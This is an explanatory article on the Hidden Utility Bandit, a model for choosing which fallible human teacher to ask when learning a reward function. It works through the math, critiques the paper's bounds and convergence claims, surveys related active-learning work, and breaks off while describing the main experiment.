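# The Hidden Utility Bandit: choosing which fallible human teacher to ask when learning a reward function

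## The problem and its formal definition

The Hidden Utility Bandit (HUB) is a mathematical model of an agent, such as a recommender system, that earns some amount of value from every choice but never observes the amount. The agent can learn what things are worth only by asking teachers, usually people, who make mistakes at different rates and charge different prices. To choose well, it has to decide when a question is worth asking and which teacher to ask.

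Rachel Freedman, Justin Svegliato and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Kyle Wray of Northeastern University set out the model and a method for solving it in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. They posted the paper as a preprint in October 2023 under the title *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it under its present title in May 2026.

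### Learning a reward from comparisons

A programmer who wants a machine to pursue a goal normally has to define the goal as a number to maximize. For a goal like "give a helpful answer", nobody knows how to define that number. Reward learning instead estimates it from human judgments, most often pairwise comparisons, in which a person says which of two alternatives is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers fit a reward model that predicts those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

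Turning choices into numbers takes a theory of how people choose, including how they get things wrong. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality. If item $i$ has utility $U(i)$ and item $j$ has utility $U(j)$, a teacher prefers $i$ with probability

$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta U(i)}}{e^{\beta U(i)} + e^{\beta U(j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(i) - U(j))}}.$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets the teacher's accuracy. If two items are worth 8 and 5 and the teacher has $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent is $-0.5 \times 3 = -1.5$, and the teacher picks the better item with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. If the items were worth 8 and 7, the same teacher would pick the better one only 62% of the time. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and at $\beta = 50$ the teacher practically never errs on either pair. Only the difference between the utilities enters the formula,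 so adding 10 to every item's value would not change the probabilities.

Freedman and colleagues adopt this model because it captures an important feature of human judgment, that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, and because it is already the dominant model in the training of language models. Nobody considers it a full account of how people judge.

### The single-teacher assumption

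Most reward-learning systems apply the formula with one utility function and one value of $\beta$ for everyone. Liu and colleagues explain that the standard model treats every label as if the same preference mechanism had produced it. Freedman and colleagues call this the single-teacher assumption, and they begin their case against it with three well-known papers from the early years of RLHF on language models.

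Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that their labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and called it poor. Freedman and colleagues cite the corresponding disagreement rates of 23% to 37%. All three teams nonetheless pooled the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, but their training objective contains one reward function and no term for who answered.

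Disagreement alone doesn't show that teachers differ, because a single noisy teacher would also contradict itself. If everyone independently picked the better answer 84% of the time, two people would agree with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$, which is about the rate that Ouyang and colleagues measured. Evidence against the assumption has to show consistent differences between people or groups, and the early papers found fairly small ones. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the labelers whose answers were used in training and 69.6% on the others, so the answers depend somewhat on who gives them, but not a lot. Stiennon and colleagues report that leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not help.

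More recent data give better evidence that teachers differ. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Some of that disagreement could be chance, since two noisy people will sometimes make the same mistake. Jha also had three language models judge the same material. All three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points on the pairs they judged consistently and by 2 to 4 points with the inconsistent ones included. This is harder to explain by chance, because if everyone were a copy of one teacher, the two groups would be interchangeable and a judge would have no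 reason to favor either.

The assumption is false to some degree, but it remains standard. *PEBS* (2026) describes RLHF as pooling many annotators into one likelihood and fitting one scalar reward. How much harm this does presumably depends on how much the teachers differ. The HUB is meant for cases where they differ widely, such as a mix of crowdworkers and specialists whose answers range from cheap to expensive.

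### Bandits and hidden states

The HUB builds on two older models of decision making. In the first, the multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses which of several options, called arms, to pull. Each pull gives a random reward from that arm's own fixed distribution. The agent doesn't know the distributions, but it sees every reward and tries to maximize the total. It therefore has to divide its pulls between the arm that looks best so far and arms it hasn't tried enough to judge.

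A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a more general model of choice over time in which the agent cannot see part of the world's state. Each action brings a reward, may change the state, and produces an observation that gives some evidence about the state. The agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over possible states, and updates it after each observation. A good strategy in a POMDP will sometimes give up reward now for evidence that leads to more reward later, and this trade-off is central to the HUB.

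### The definition

Freedman and colleagues define a HUB as a tuple $\langle I, U, C, \beta, F, Q, \gamma \rangle$:

- **Items** ($I$): a set of $N$ outcomes that the agent can recognize when it meets them, such as types of paper.
- **Utility function** ($U$): the value of each item, somewhere between a lowest value $u_{\min}$ and a highest value $u_{\max}$. All the teachers share this one function; people whose values differ fall outside the model.
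- **Arms** ($C$): the $K$ options open to the agent. Arm $k$ returns an item at random from a fixed distribution $D^k$.
- **Rationality parameters** ($\beta$): one number for each of the $M$ teachers, to use in the Boltzmann formula.
- **Query costs** ($F$): the price of one question to each teacher.
- **Query profile** ($Q$): the probability that a question concerns any given pair of items. The authors keep this random, which means that the agent chooses whom to ask but not what to ask about.
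- **Discount factor** ($\gamma$): a number below 1 that shrinks later utility. A unit of utility $t$ steps from now counts as $\gamma^t$.

The agent knows all of this except the utility function and the arm distributions. Assuming that it knows every teacher's $\beta$ is generous, but the paper partly makes up for this by giving a procedure for estimating $\beta$.

At each step the agent either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives that item's utility, but doesn't see the utility. If it asks a teacher, it sees two items and which of them the teacher prefers, and it incurs the teacher's cost $f$. The sign of $f$ varies in the paper. The definition adds $f$ to the agent's total, so $f$ has to be zero or negative there, while the POMDP version subtracts it. In both versions, asking never increases the total. The agent aims to maximize the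 expected discounted sum of everything it receives, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t u_t\right]$, including the utility it can't see.

The expected value of arm $k$ is $\sum_i D^k(i)\,U(i)$, so the agent needs to learn about both the arm's distribution over items, $D^k$, and the items' utilities, $U$. Pulling an arm gives evidence only about its distribution, and asking a teacher gives evidence only about the utilities.

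The agent also gets only one action per step, so when it asks a teacher, it gives up the utility of the arm it could have pulled, on top of the query cost. In the paper's example, an agent pulls one arm and gets an apple, worth 8, then pulls another and gets a banana, worth 2, but can't tell that the apple was better. On the third step it asks an expert instead of pulling an arm, and the expert prefers apples. From then on it pulls the apple arm. Giving up one fruit was worthwhile because many steps remained, but it might not have been with only two left.

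### Which conference to recommend

The paper's main example is a system that recommends AI conferences to a PhD student looking for papers to read. The three types of paper are Application, worth 8 to this student, Benchmark, worth 5, and Theory, worth 1. These values are invented. The arms are three conferences, ICLR, ICML and AAAI, which publish the types in different proportions.

| Conference | Share of Application (8) | Share of Benchmark (5) | Share of Theory (1) | Expected value |
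|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| ICML | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

The ICLR figure, for instance, is $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 1 = 6.6$. Each day the system either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper. If it recommends a conference, the student reads a paper drawn from it. The professors charge nothing and have $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50, so the first guesses, the second does barely better than guessing, and the third is almost always right.

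Suppose the system already knows the proportions in the table and has learned for certain that Application papers beat Benchmark papers, which beat Theory papers. That is enough to rule out AAAI. It has the same share of Application papers as ICML, and Theory papers in place of most of ICML's Benchmark papers. But the order doesn't settle the choice between ICLR and ICML. Write $a$ for the value of an Application paper and keep the other two values at 5 and 1. ICLR is better when

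$$0.8a + 0.2 > 0.2a + 4, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a > \frac{3.8}{0.6} \approx 6.33.$$

Freedman and colleagues illustrate this by comparing $a = 8$ with $a = 6$. ICLR is the better choice at 8 (6.6 to 5.6) but the worse one at 6 (5.0 to 5.2), although the order of the three types is the same. Their numbers imply that ICLR is better when the gap between Application and Benchmark is more than a third of the gap between Benchmark and Theory. The system therefore has to learn at least the relative sizes of these gaps.

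Always asking the most reliable professor can leave the learner unable to tell how much more valuable one kind of paper is than another. The professor with $\beta = 50$ will prefer Application to Benchmark papers almost every time, whether Application papers are worth 8 or 6, so those answers don't distinguish the two cases. A less reliable professor can be more useful to ask, because their error rate depends on the difference in value.

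The example also shows that asking questions can reduce the total reward even when the professors charge nothing, because each day of questions delays the recommendations. Take a discount factor of 0.99, the value in the paper's experiments, and a system that would otherwise always recommend ICML. Its discounted total would be $5.6/(1 - 0.99) = 560$. Recommending ICLR from the first day would bring 660, but each day of questions beforehand multiplies that figure by 0.99. After 16 days of questions the system can still expect about 562, but after 17 it can expect 556, which is less than if it had never asked. So even if the questions were certain to reveal the right answer, this system should spend at most 16 days asking them.

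### Two neighboring problems

In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees the payout of every pull, so it will eventually find the best arm if it keeps trying them all. In a HUB, the agent sees only which item each pull produces, not the item's utility. It could pull arms forever, learn every distribution exactly, and still not know which arm to prefer. The HUB generalizes the ordinary bandit because it reduces to one when the agent knows the utility function from the start and can therefore work out the payout from the item.

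The other close relative is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine work together to maximize a shared reward that only the human knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues in 2014 and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the best joint play as one in which the human chooses actions partly to inform the machine, and the machine interprets them as deliberate hints. Because the meaning of an action depends on how the machine will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on why the human took it, solving the game requires working out both strategies together.

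Freedman and colleagues treat the HUB as an assistance game with several humans who act only when the agent asks them a question. The Boltzmann formula fixes how they respond, so an answer means the same thing whatever the agent is planning. This removes the circularity and leaves only the agent's strategy to compute. The utilities and arm distributions are hidden, but they also stay the same throughout. The HUB is therefore a fairly simple kind of POMDP.

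The HUB paper describes the gain in terms of complexity theory. Assistance games are a kind of decentralized POMDP, a class of problems that is NEXP-complete, so no fast algorithm can solve the whole class. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because researchers have known for some time how to rewrite an assistance game as a POMDP and have since found an exponentially more efficient way to solve it. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, though, the planning is still too slow to carry out while the machine is running. For an online version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms with an approximation factor of $1 - 1/e$, about 63% of the optimum, and proves that no efficient algorithm can do better unless RP = NP, which most theorists doubt. *AssistanceZero* handles a game with around $10^{400}$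 possible goals. Solving a POMDP exactly is usually infeasible too, so the HUB paper also relies on approximation.

The HUB makes the problem easier, but it doesn't let teachers choose what to tell the system. A professor who knew that the system was deciding between ICLR and ICML could tell it that Application papers are worth far more than Benchmark papers, or could at least pick a comparison relevant to the decision. In a HUB, the professor can only answer when asked, by giving a preference between two types of paper drawn at random from the query profile.

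## What a fallible teacher's answers reveal

A noisy professor's error rate depends on the gap in value between the two papers being compared. Freedman and colleagues therefore conclude that their recommender should sometimes ask Professor 2, whose $\beta$ is 0.01, instead of the nearly perfect Professor 3.

The argument needs the Boltzmann formula, or some other known relation between gap and error rate, because otherwise the agent can't work back from one to the other. If a teacher prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $P$, solving the formula for the gap gives

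$$\Delta_{ij} = U(i) - U(j) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If a teacher with $\beta = 0.5$ prefers Application to Benchmark papers 82% of the time, the implied utility gap is $2 \ln(0.82/0.18)$, or about 3. If the rate is 62%, the implied gap is about 1. The choice between ICLR and ICML in the paper's example depends on these two gaps.

### How much noise helps

The agent sees only the teacher's answers, not $P$. Out of 25 answers, this teacher will favor Application papers about 20 times if the gap is 3 and about 16 times if it is 1. If the agent infers a gap of 3 from 19 or more such answers, and a gap of 1 from fewer, it will be right about 87% of the time. The table gives the number of answers needed for the same reliability at other values of $\beta$. These counts follow from the formula if the two gaps are equally likely at the start; the paper doesn't report them.

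| Teacher's β | Prefers Application if the gap is 3 | Prefers Application if the gap is 1 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (Professor 2) | 50.75% | 50.25% | about 49,000 |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 25 |
| 1.3 | 98.0% | 78.6% | 12 |
| 50 (Professor 3) | practically 100% | practically 100% | more than $10^{21}$ |

The principle is sound, but the paper's example barely shows it. Even if Professor 2 answered a question at each of an experiment's 1,000 steps, the agent would learn almost nothing about the size of the gap.

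The ideal teacher for measuring a gap is the one whose answers have the most Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For one answer, it equals $\beta^2 P(1-P)$. With the gap held fixed, this peaks when $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.4, where the teacher is right about 92% of the time. The ideal $\beta$ is therefore about 0.8 for a gap of 3 and 2.4 for a gap of 1. Professor 2 would be ideal if the papers' values differed by about 240.

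A perfect teacher could reveal more than an order if the agent could ask about whole conferences instead of single papers. Suppose Professor 3 compared conferences and the formula applied to their expected values. If Application papers were worth 8, the professor would choose ICLR. If they were worth 6, ICML would lead by only 0.2, but $50 \times 0.2 = 10$, so the professor would still choose correctly 99.995% of the time. One question would be enough to tell the two values apart. Economists measure strength of preference in a similar way, by asking people to choose between gambles. Noisy teachers are valuable partly because the HUB allows only comparisons of single items.

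### Choosing a teacher for each question

Which teacher is most informative also depends on what the learner already knows. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, turned this into a rule for choosing a teacher before every question. Their learner knows each teacher's $\beta$ and holds a belief over the weights $w$ of a reward function. Given a random pair of items, it computes, for each teacher, the beliefs that the two possible answers would lead to. It then asks the teacher whose answer should leave the smallest error on average:

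$$\beta^* = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{I \mid w}\big[\,\mathcal{M}\big(P(w \mid I),\, w\big)\big].$$

Here $I$ is the answer and $\mathcal{M}$ measures how far a belief is from the truth. Two measures are tested: the mean squared distance from the true weights, and the log loss, which is low when the belief gives the true weights a high probability. The rule is greedy, meaning it looks only one question ahead. Asking a question carries no penalty, and the learner's only task is to learn.

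Applying the rule to bell-shaped beliefs about a single gap shows which teachers it favors. If the belief is centered on zero, the learner doesn't know which item is better, and the most accurate teacher is best to ask. Accurate teachers are also better when the belief is very broad, because one reliable answer rules out a lot. Once the learner is fairly sure of the order and has a narrower belief about the gap, a teacher with $\beta$ near 1 can be more informative.

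Barnett and colleagues also prove that a learner's belief converges to the true weights if the learner asks infinitely many random questions of teachers whose $\beta$ is positive and finite. The proof compares the true weights with any wrong candidate. On average, each answer shifts the odds toward the true weights by an amount that depends on how much the two predictions differ. At $\beta = 0$, both predict a coin flip, so the odds never move. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, both predict the same answer whenever they rank the two items in the same order, so the answers can't distinguish the true weights from a candidate that ranks every pair correctly. Between these extremes, a candidate that gets the utility gap between two items wrong also gets the frequency of each answer wrong. The starting belief must not rule out the true weights, and the questions must vary enough to distinguish them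 from every wrong candidate, a condition that the proof leaves implicit.

They tested the greedy rule on simulated restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant has a cleanliness score and a spiciness score from 1 to 10, and is either vegan-friendly or not. The learner has to find the weight, between −10 and 10, that the reward function gives each of these three features. It can ask 21 teachers, whose rationality $\beta$ is spaced evenly from 0 to 4. In 100 runs of 100 questions, each run with new weights, the greedy rule produced more accurate beliefs than always asking the most rational teacher, asking one at random, or always asking one with $\beta = 1$. The most informative teacher had a high $\beta$ at first and a lower one as the learner's belief narrowed.

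The less rational teachers in this simulation are still very accurate. With these ranges, the root-mean-square difference in reward between two random restaurants is about 30, and even a teacher with $\beta = 0.2$ picks the better of two restaurants that far apart 99.8% of the time. The simulation therefore supports asking competent people who sometimes err when two options have similar rewards, but it gives no reason to seek out someone like Professor 2.

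Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, had already argued more broadly that irrational behavior can reveal more than rational behavior. In one of their simulations, a driver merges into traffic and an observer tries to infer which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same under all four, so the observer gains only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.386. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will go off the road to overtake if speed matters enough, and the observer gains 0.696 units, about half the maximum.

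They also proved that in some choices between two actions, a perfectly rational person reveals nothing about the reward while a Boltzmann-rational one reveals everything, however many rewards are possible. Learning everything requires knowing the person's exact choice probabilities, which a real observer has to estimate from choices that carry at most one bit each. Professor 2's exact probabilities would also identify the gap perfectly if the agent had time to learn them.

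### Naive inference

The simplest method in the HUB paper, naive inference, applies the inverted formula directly. For a fixed number of steps $T$, the agent either pulls a random arm and records the item or asks about a random pair and records the answer, with equal probability. Then it stops exploring and does four calculations:

1. It estimates each arm's distribution from the share of pulls that returned each item.
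2. It estimates $P$ for each pair from the share of answers that favored each item.
3. It converts each $P$ into a gap, using the $\beta$ of one teacher selected in advance.
4. It finds the largest gap, gives the lower item of that pair the lowest allowed utility, $u_{\min}$, and places the other items above it according to their gaps.

From then on, it always pulls the arm with the highest estimated value.

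Freedman and colleagues state that the estimated distributions and utilities converge to the true ones as $T$ goes to infinity. The proof is short. The recorded shares approach the true probabilities, and the formula turns true probabilities into true gaps. This much is right, as long as the selected teacher's $\beta$ is positive and finite and the relevant pairs keep coming up. The fourth calculation contains an error, though. If $y$ is the lowest item, the paper estimates every other item as

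$$\hat U(i) = \frac{u_{\max}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\,\Delta_{iy} + u_{\min}.$$

As printed, the formula gives utilities that converge to the truth only if the lower bound is 0 and some item has a utility of 0. The gaps are already in units of utility, so they need no rescaling, but the fraction rescales them unless $u_{\min} = 0$. Adding $u_{\min}$ is then correct only if the lowest item is worth exactly that much. With bounds of 1 and 8 and the example's true values of 8, 5 and 1, the gaps above the lowest item are 7 and 4, so the formula gives $\tfrac{8}{7} \times 7 + 1 = 9$ and $\tfrac{8}{7} \times 4 + 1 \approx 5.6$, instead of 8 and 5.

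The error usually does not affect the choice of arm. Multiplying every utility by the same positive factor and adding the same amount to each leaves the ranking of the arms unchanged, and the factor is positive whenever $u_{\max}$ is positive.

A related problem is harder to fix. Comparisons reveal differences in utility but not its overall level, so the agent has to get the level from its starting assumptions. The level matters because it determines how much the agent gives up when it asks a question. In the earlier calculation, moving from ICML to ICLR justified up to 16 days of questions. If every paper were worth 10 more, the same improvement would justify only 6 days, because the agent would go without a more valuable paper each time it asked.

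Convergence in the limit also puts no bound on how long the agent must wait for accurate estimates. If it learns from Professor 3, it will almost certainly see no mistakes, and the formula will return infinite gaps. The paper's experiments use Professor 2, with at most 200 steps of exploration. That allows about 100 questions, or 33 for each of the three pairs. The standard error of each estimated gap is then $2/(0.01\sqrt{33}) \approx 35$, while the widest gap in the example is 7.

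### The bounds on the number of questions

The paper gives an upper and a lower bound on the number of questions $t$. Both use a confidence level $\kappa$ and the worst-case accuracy $p$, which is the accuracy of the least reliable teacher on the closest pair. The upper bound is meant to cover the questions needed to learn the utilities:

$$t \le \frac{r(1-p)}{p\,\kappa},$$

where $r$ is the number of correct answers that learning requires. With $p = 0.75$, $\kappa = 0.95$ and $r = 100$, this gives about 35 questions, which can't contain 100 correct answers. Lowering the confidence to 0.5 raises the bound to 67, so the agent would need more questions to be less sure.

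Two changes fix this. First, $r$ has to be added to get the total number of questions, because the proof bounds only the wrong answers that come before the last correct one needed. Second, $\kappa$ has to be read as the tolerated probability of failure, since no other reading makes sense. Setting $\kappa$ to 0.05 then gives a bound of 667 wrong answers, or 767 questions in all, and the bound now rises as the tolerance shrinks. It is valid but very loose, since about 145 questions would be enough.

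The lower bound concerns the questions needed to get at least one correct answer on every pair of the $N$ items:

$$t \ge \frac{N(N-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{\log(\kappa/p)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For three items, with $p = 0.75$ and $\kappa = 0.95$, it comes to about −0.5 questions. If $\kappa$ is again a 5% chance of failure, it comes to 5.9, close to the 6.5 that results from requiring each pair to have at most a 5% chance of getting no correct answer.

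Even with these repairs, the bounds don't capture what makes the problem hard. They are based on the number of correct answers, but the size of a utility gap is inferred from how often the answers are wrong. As $p$ approaches 1, the lower bound falls to zero and the upper bound allows for almost no mistakes, so a perfect teacher looks ideal. But a perfect teacher's answers can't reveal the utilities at all, so $r$ would have to be infinite. The authors call $r$ nontrivial to calculate and suggest estimating it from experiments. The bounds don't help in their example because Professor 1 guesses, which makes $p$ exactly 0.5, and the authors note that the bounds are informative only above that.

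### Earlier work on choosing among labelers

Freedman and colleagues claim too broadly that the teacher selection problem is, to the best of their knowledge, new. Researchers in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label, had also worked on choosing the people since at least 2008. In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) dropped the usual assumption of a single labeler who is always right, always answers and always charges the same price.

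*Active Learning from Crowds* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2011) presents a method that chooses the example and the labeler together, and learns from the data which labelers are reliable on which examples. In one illustration, three simulated labelers were each 80% accurate on their own part of the data and 55% accurate elsewhere. After 600 rounds, the program had never asked the labeler whose specialty lay far from the boundary between the two classes. *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, 2012) lets the learner ask any subset of teachers, counting each teacher asked as one unit, without knowing in advance who is an expert on what. It proves limits on both the learner's errors and the number of questions it asks.

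Kyle Wray, who co-wrote the HUB paper, also co-wrote the closest precedent, *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2016). It treats the choice among fallible, reluctant and differently priced labelers as a POMDP, the kind of model the HUB paper also uses. The hidden state is the number of correct and incorrect labels collected so far, and each action is a choice of whom to ask. In one test, a perfect labeler cost 100 times as much as two very poor ones. Donmez and Carbonell's rules chose the cheap labelers, while the POMDP method chose the perfect one. The HUB paper cites none of these four works.

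The HUB differs from this line of research partly in the kind of feedback it uses. When labelers have fixed error rates, a worse one is never more informative than a better one at the same price. A learner could take a labeler who is right 90% of the time, flip 12.5% of the answers at random, and have the equivalent of a labeler who is right 80% of the time. Yan and colleagues therefore always ask the labeler they expect to be most reliable. With comparisons, the learner can't imitate a noisy professor by flipping a perfect professor's answers, because the right number of flips depends on the gap in utility, which it is trying to learn. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* made this point about comparisons before the HUB was introduced.

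The HUB's addition is that the agent earns utility while it learns and gives some up whenever it asks a teacher. Wray and Zilberstein's program only collects labels until its budget or data run out. Dekel and colleagues' learner decides whether to ask, but it makes a prediction every round either way, so it never loses a turn by asking.

The HUB's agent still can't choose which question to ask. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) removes that restriction for a learner that only gathers feedback. Its method chooses the pair of chatbot answers and the teacher together, based on how much Fisher information the combination would add. It also lets each teacher's $\beta$ vary by topic, so a teacher can be a good judge of economics but a poor judge of music.

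## Active teacher selection and its main experiment

Each time the agent in a HUB asks a teacher a question, it gives up a chance to pull an arm. Active teacher selection (ATS), the method that Freedman and colleagues propose, weighs asking against pulling at each step. It first rewrites the HUB as a POMDP whose hidden state contains everything the agent doesn't know, and then uses a planner that simulates possible futures to choose the next action.

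### The HUB as a POMDP

A state of the HUB-POMDP consists of a utility function and a distribution for each arm. In the conference example, it specifies what each type of paper is worth and what mix of papers each conference publishes. The agent's actions can change its belief about the state but not the state itself.

The actions are the arms and the teachers, so the example has six. In state $s = (U, D)$, the reward is

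$$R(s, a) = \begin{cases} \sum_i D^a(i)\,U(i) & \text{if } a \text{ is an arm} \\ -f_a & \text{if } a \text{ is a teacher.} \end{cases}$$

The reward in the HUB is the utility of the particular item drawn, but replacing it with the arm's average utility doesn't change the expected total. After pulling an arm, the agent observes one of three types of paper. After asking a teacher, it observes one of three pairs and one of two answers, so there are six possible observations.

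Because the state stays fixed, updating the belief takes one multiplication per state. After action $a$ and observation $\omega$,

$$b'(s) \propto \Pr(\omega \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

Suppose the agent knows that Benchmark papers are worth 5 and considers Application papers equally likely to be worth 8 or 6. If a teacher with $\beta = 0.5$ prefers an Application paper to a Benchmark paper, the probability that Application papers are worth 8 rises from 50% to 57%. The same answer from Professor 2, with $\beta = 0.01$, raises it only to 50.2%, and from Professor 3, with $\beta = 50$, leaves it at almost exactly 50%.

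Utilities and paper shares can take only a limited set of values, which keeps these updates exact. Even a coarse grid produces many states. If shares move in steps of 0.2, as in the example, each conference has 21 possible mixes, so three conferences have 9,261 combinations, not counting the utilities.

ATS has two versions. With specific selection, asking each teacher is a separate action, so the agent decides whom to ask. With general selection, the agent has a single "ask" action and gets a random teacher. General selection makes planning easier because there are fewer actions to compare, and Freedman and colleagues consider it closer to ordinary RLHF, where the learner cannot choose who answers.

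### From belief to action

The planner is POMCPOW, short for partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, developed for problems such as robot control. It builds a tree of imagined histories, each a sequence of actions and observations that could follow from the present. For one real decision, it repeats these steps many times:

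1. It draws a state at random from the current belief and treats it as the truth for this simulation.
2. At each history $h$ in the tree, it picks the action with the highest value of $Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\ln N(h)/N(h,a)}$. Here $Q$ is the action's average result so far, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much to favor actions it has rarely tried.
3. It uses the drawn state to generate an item or an answer, and to calculate the reward. The real agent can't see utilities, but in a simulation they are part of the drawn state.
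4. When it reaches a history it hasn't visited before, it estimates the remaining value with a rollout, a quick simulation in which the agent follows a simple fixed rule.
5. It adds up the discounted rewards and updates the averages of the actions it took.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average at the root of the tree, updates its belief based on what actually happens, and plans again from there.

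POMCPOW mainly changes how a planner represents the agent's future beliefs. Its predecessor, POMCP, attaches a simulated state to an imagined history only if that state generated exactly the same observations. When observations are continuous, such as sensor readings, no two match, so each history has only one state. The planner then behaves as though the agent will know everything after one more step. In a HUB, this mistake would stop the agent from ever asking a question, because it would always expect to learn the utilities at the next step without asking. POMCPOW avoids this by keeping many states at each history and weighting them by how well they predict the observation. The HUB has at most six observations per action, though, so it doesn't really have this problem, and plain POMCP would probably have worked too.

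### Why the imagined futures pull the best arm

The rollout rule matters more here. Freedman and colleagues tried three: take random actions, pull random arms, or find the arm that looks best under the current belief and keep pulling it. The best-arm rule earned the most on their recommendation tasks. They explain that a good agent mostly pulls the arm it thinks is best, so rollouts that do the same give more accurate values.

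A small example shows what goes wrong with random rollouts. Suppose the system knows the three conferences' proportions but has not determined which of two sets of values is correct. Application, Benchmark and Theory papers are worth 8, 5 and 1 respectively in the first set, and 1, 5 and 8 in the second. Without more information, ICML is the best choice, at 4.9 on average. Any question to Professor 3 would show which set is correct, because the two sets imply opposite answers for every pair. The system could then recommend ICLR in the first case, for 6.6, or AAAI in the second, for 6.0.

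| Rollout rule | Estimated value of recommending ICML now | Estimated value of asking Professor 3 now |
|---|---|---|
| Pull random arms | 467 | 462 |
| Pull the best-looking arm | 490 | 624 |

These values follow from the example's numbers with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that pulls arms at random gains nothing from an answer, so random rollouts make asking look like a wasted day. A deeper tree search would eventually correct the estimate but would take many more simulations. The best-arm rule gives the answer its correct value immediately, provided that the belief it uses includes the simulated answer.

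The rule assumes that the agent will never ask another question, so it undervalues teachers whose answers help only in large numbers. In this case, ICML would remain the best choice after one answer from Professor 2, whatever the answer was. A planner using best-arm rollouts therefore estimates almost no benefit from asking Professor 2 a first question.

### What the planner guarantees

Freedman and colleagues state that ATS converges to the Bayes-optimal action as the number of simulations per decision grows. This action has the highest expected discounted total utility given the agent's current belief, including the value of whatever the agent will learn later. They prefer this standard to regret, the usual measure for bandits, which compares the agent with an oracle that always pulls the best arm. The oracle never needs to ask questions, so the comparison leaves out their value and cost.

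*The Hidden Utility Bandit* says that ATS inherits POMCPOW's guarantee of converging to an optimal solution, but POMCPOW had no such guarantee. The convergence theorem in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's paper covers a modified version of POMCP and shows that it converges to the wrong strategy. Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019), in *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*, wrote that nobody had yet proved that POMCPOW finds an optimal solution, even with unlimited computation.

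I think the claim is nevertheless likely to hold for the HUB.

Lim and colleagues describe a difficulty that comes from large or continuous observation spaces, but the HUB's observation space is small and finite. Freedman and colleagues also cite David Silver and Joel Veness, whose 2010 proof that POMCP converges covers finite problems of this kind.

No one has proved how close ATS gets to optimal with a limited number of simulations. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the way the HUB ties the cost of information to the value of future actions. Lim and colleagues prove a convergence rate for a simpler planner, but that planner explores every branch of the tree. With the example's six actions and 100 sampled states, looking three steps ahead would mean about 216 million branches at the deepest level. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*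 (2022) offers a more practical route by proving that guarantees for planning with a finite sample of states carry over to the original POMDP, although using them in a HUB would mean replacing POMCPOW with another planner. The evidence for ATS is experimental, and the HUB paper doesn't report how many simulations ATS ran per decision or how far ahead it looked.

### The recommendation experiment

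The main experiment uses 20 versions of the conference problem, each with its own utilities and paper distributions. In every version, the first conference is the best, no two conferences have the same mix of papers, and none publishes only one type. The professors are the same three as in the original example, and there is again no penalty for asking them. Freedman and colleagues ran each algorithm 25 times on each version, for 1,000 steps per run.

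Freedman and colleagues compared ATS with two random strategies and three versions of naive inference. "Random" picks among all six actions, and "Random Arms" picks only among the conferences. The naive versions explore for 50, 100 or 200 steps and learn the utilities from Professor 2's answers. They were chosen to represent standard RLHF practice, which also fits its reward model once to a fixed batch of comparisons.

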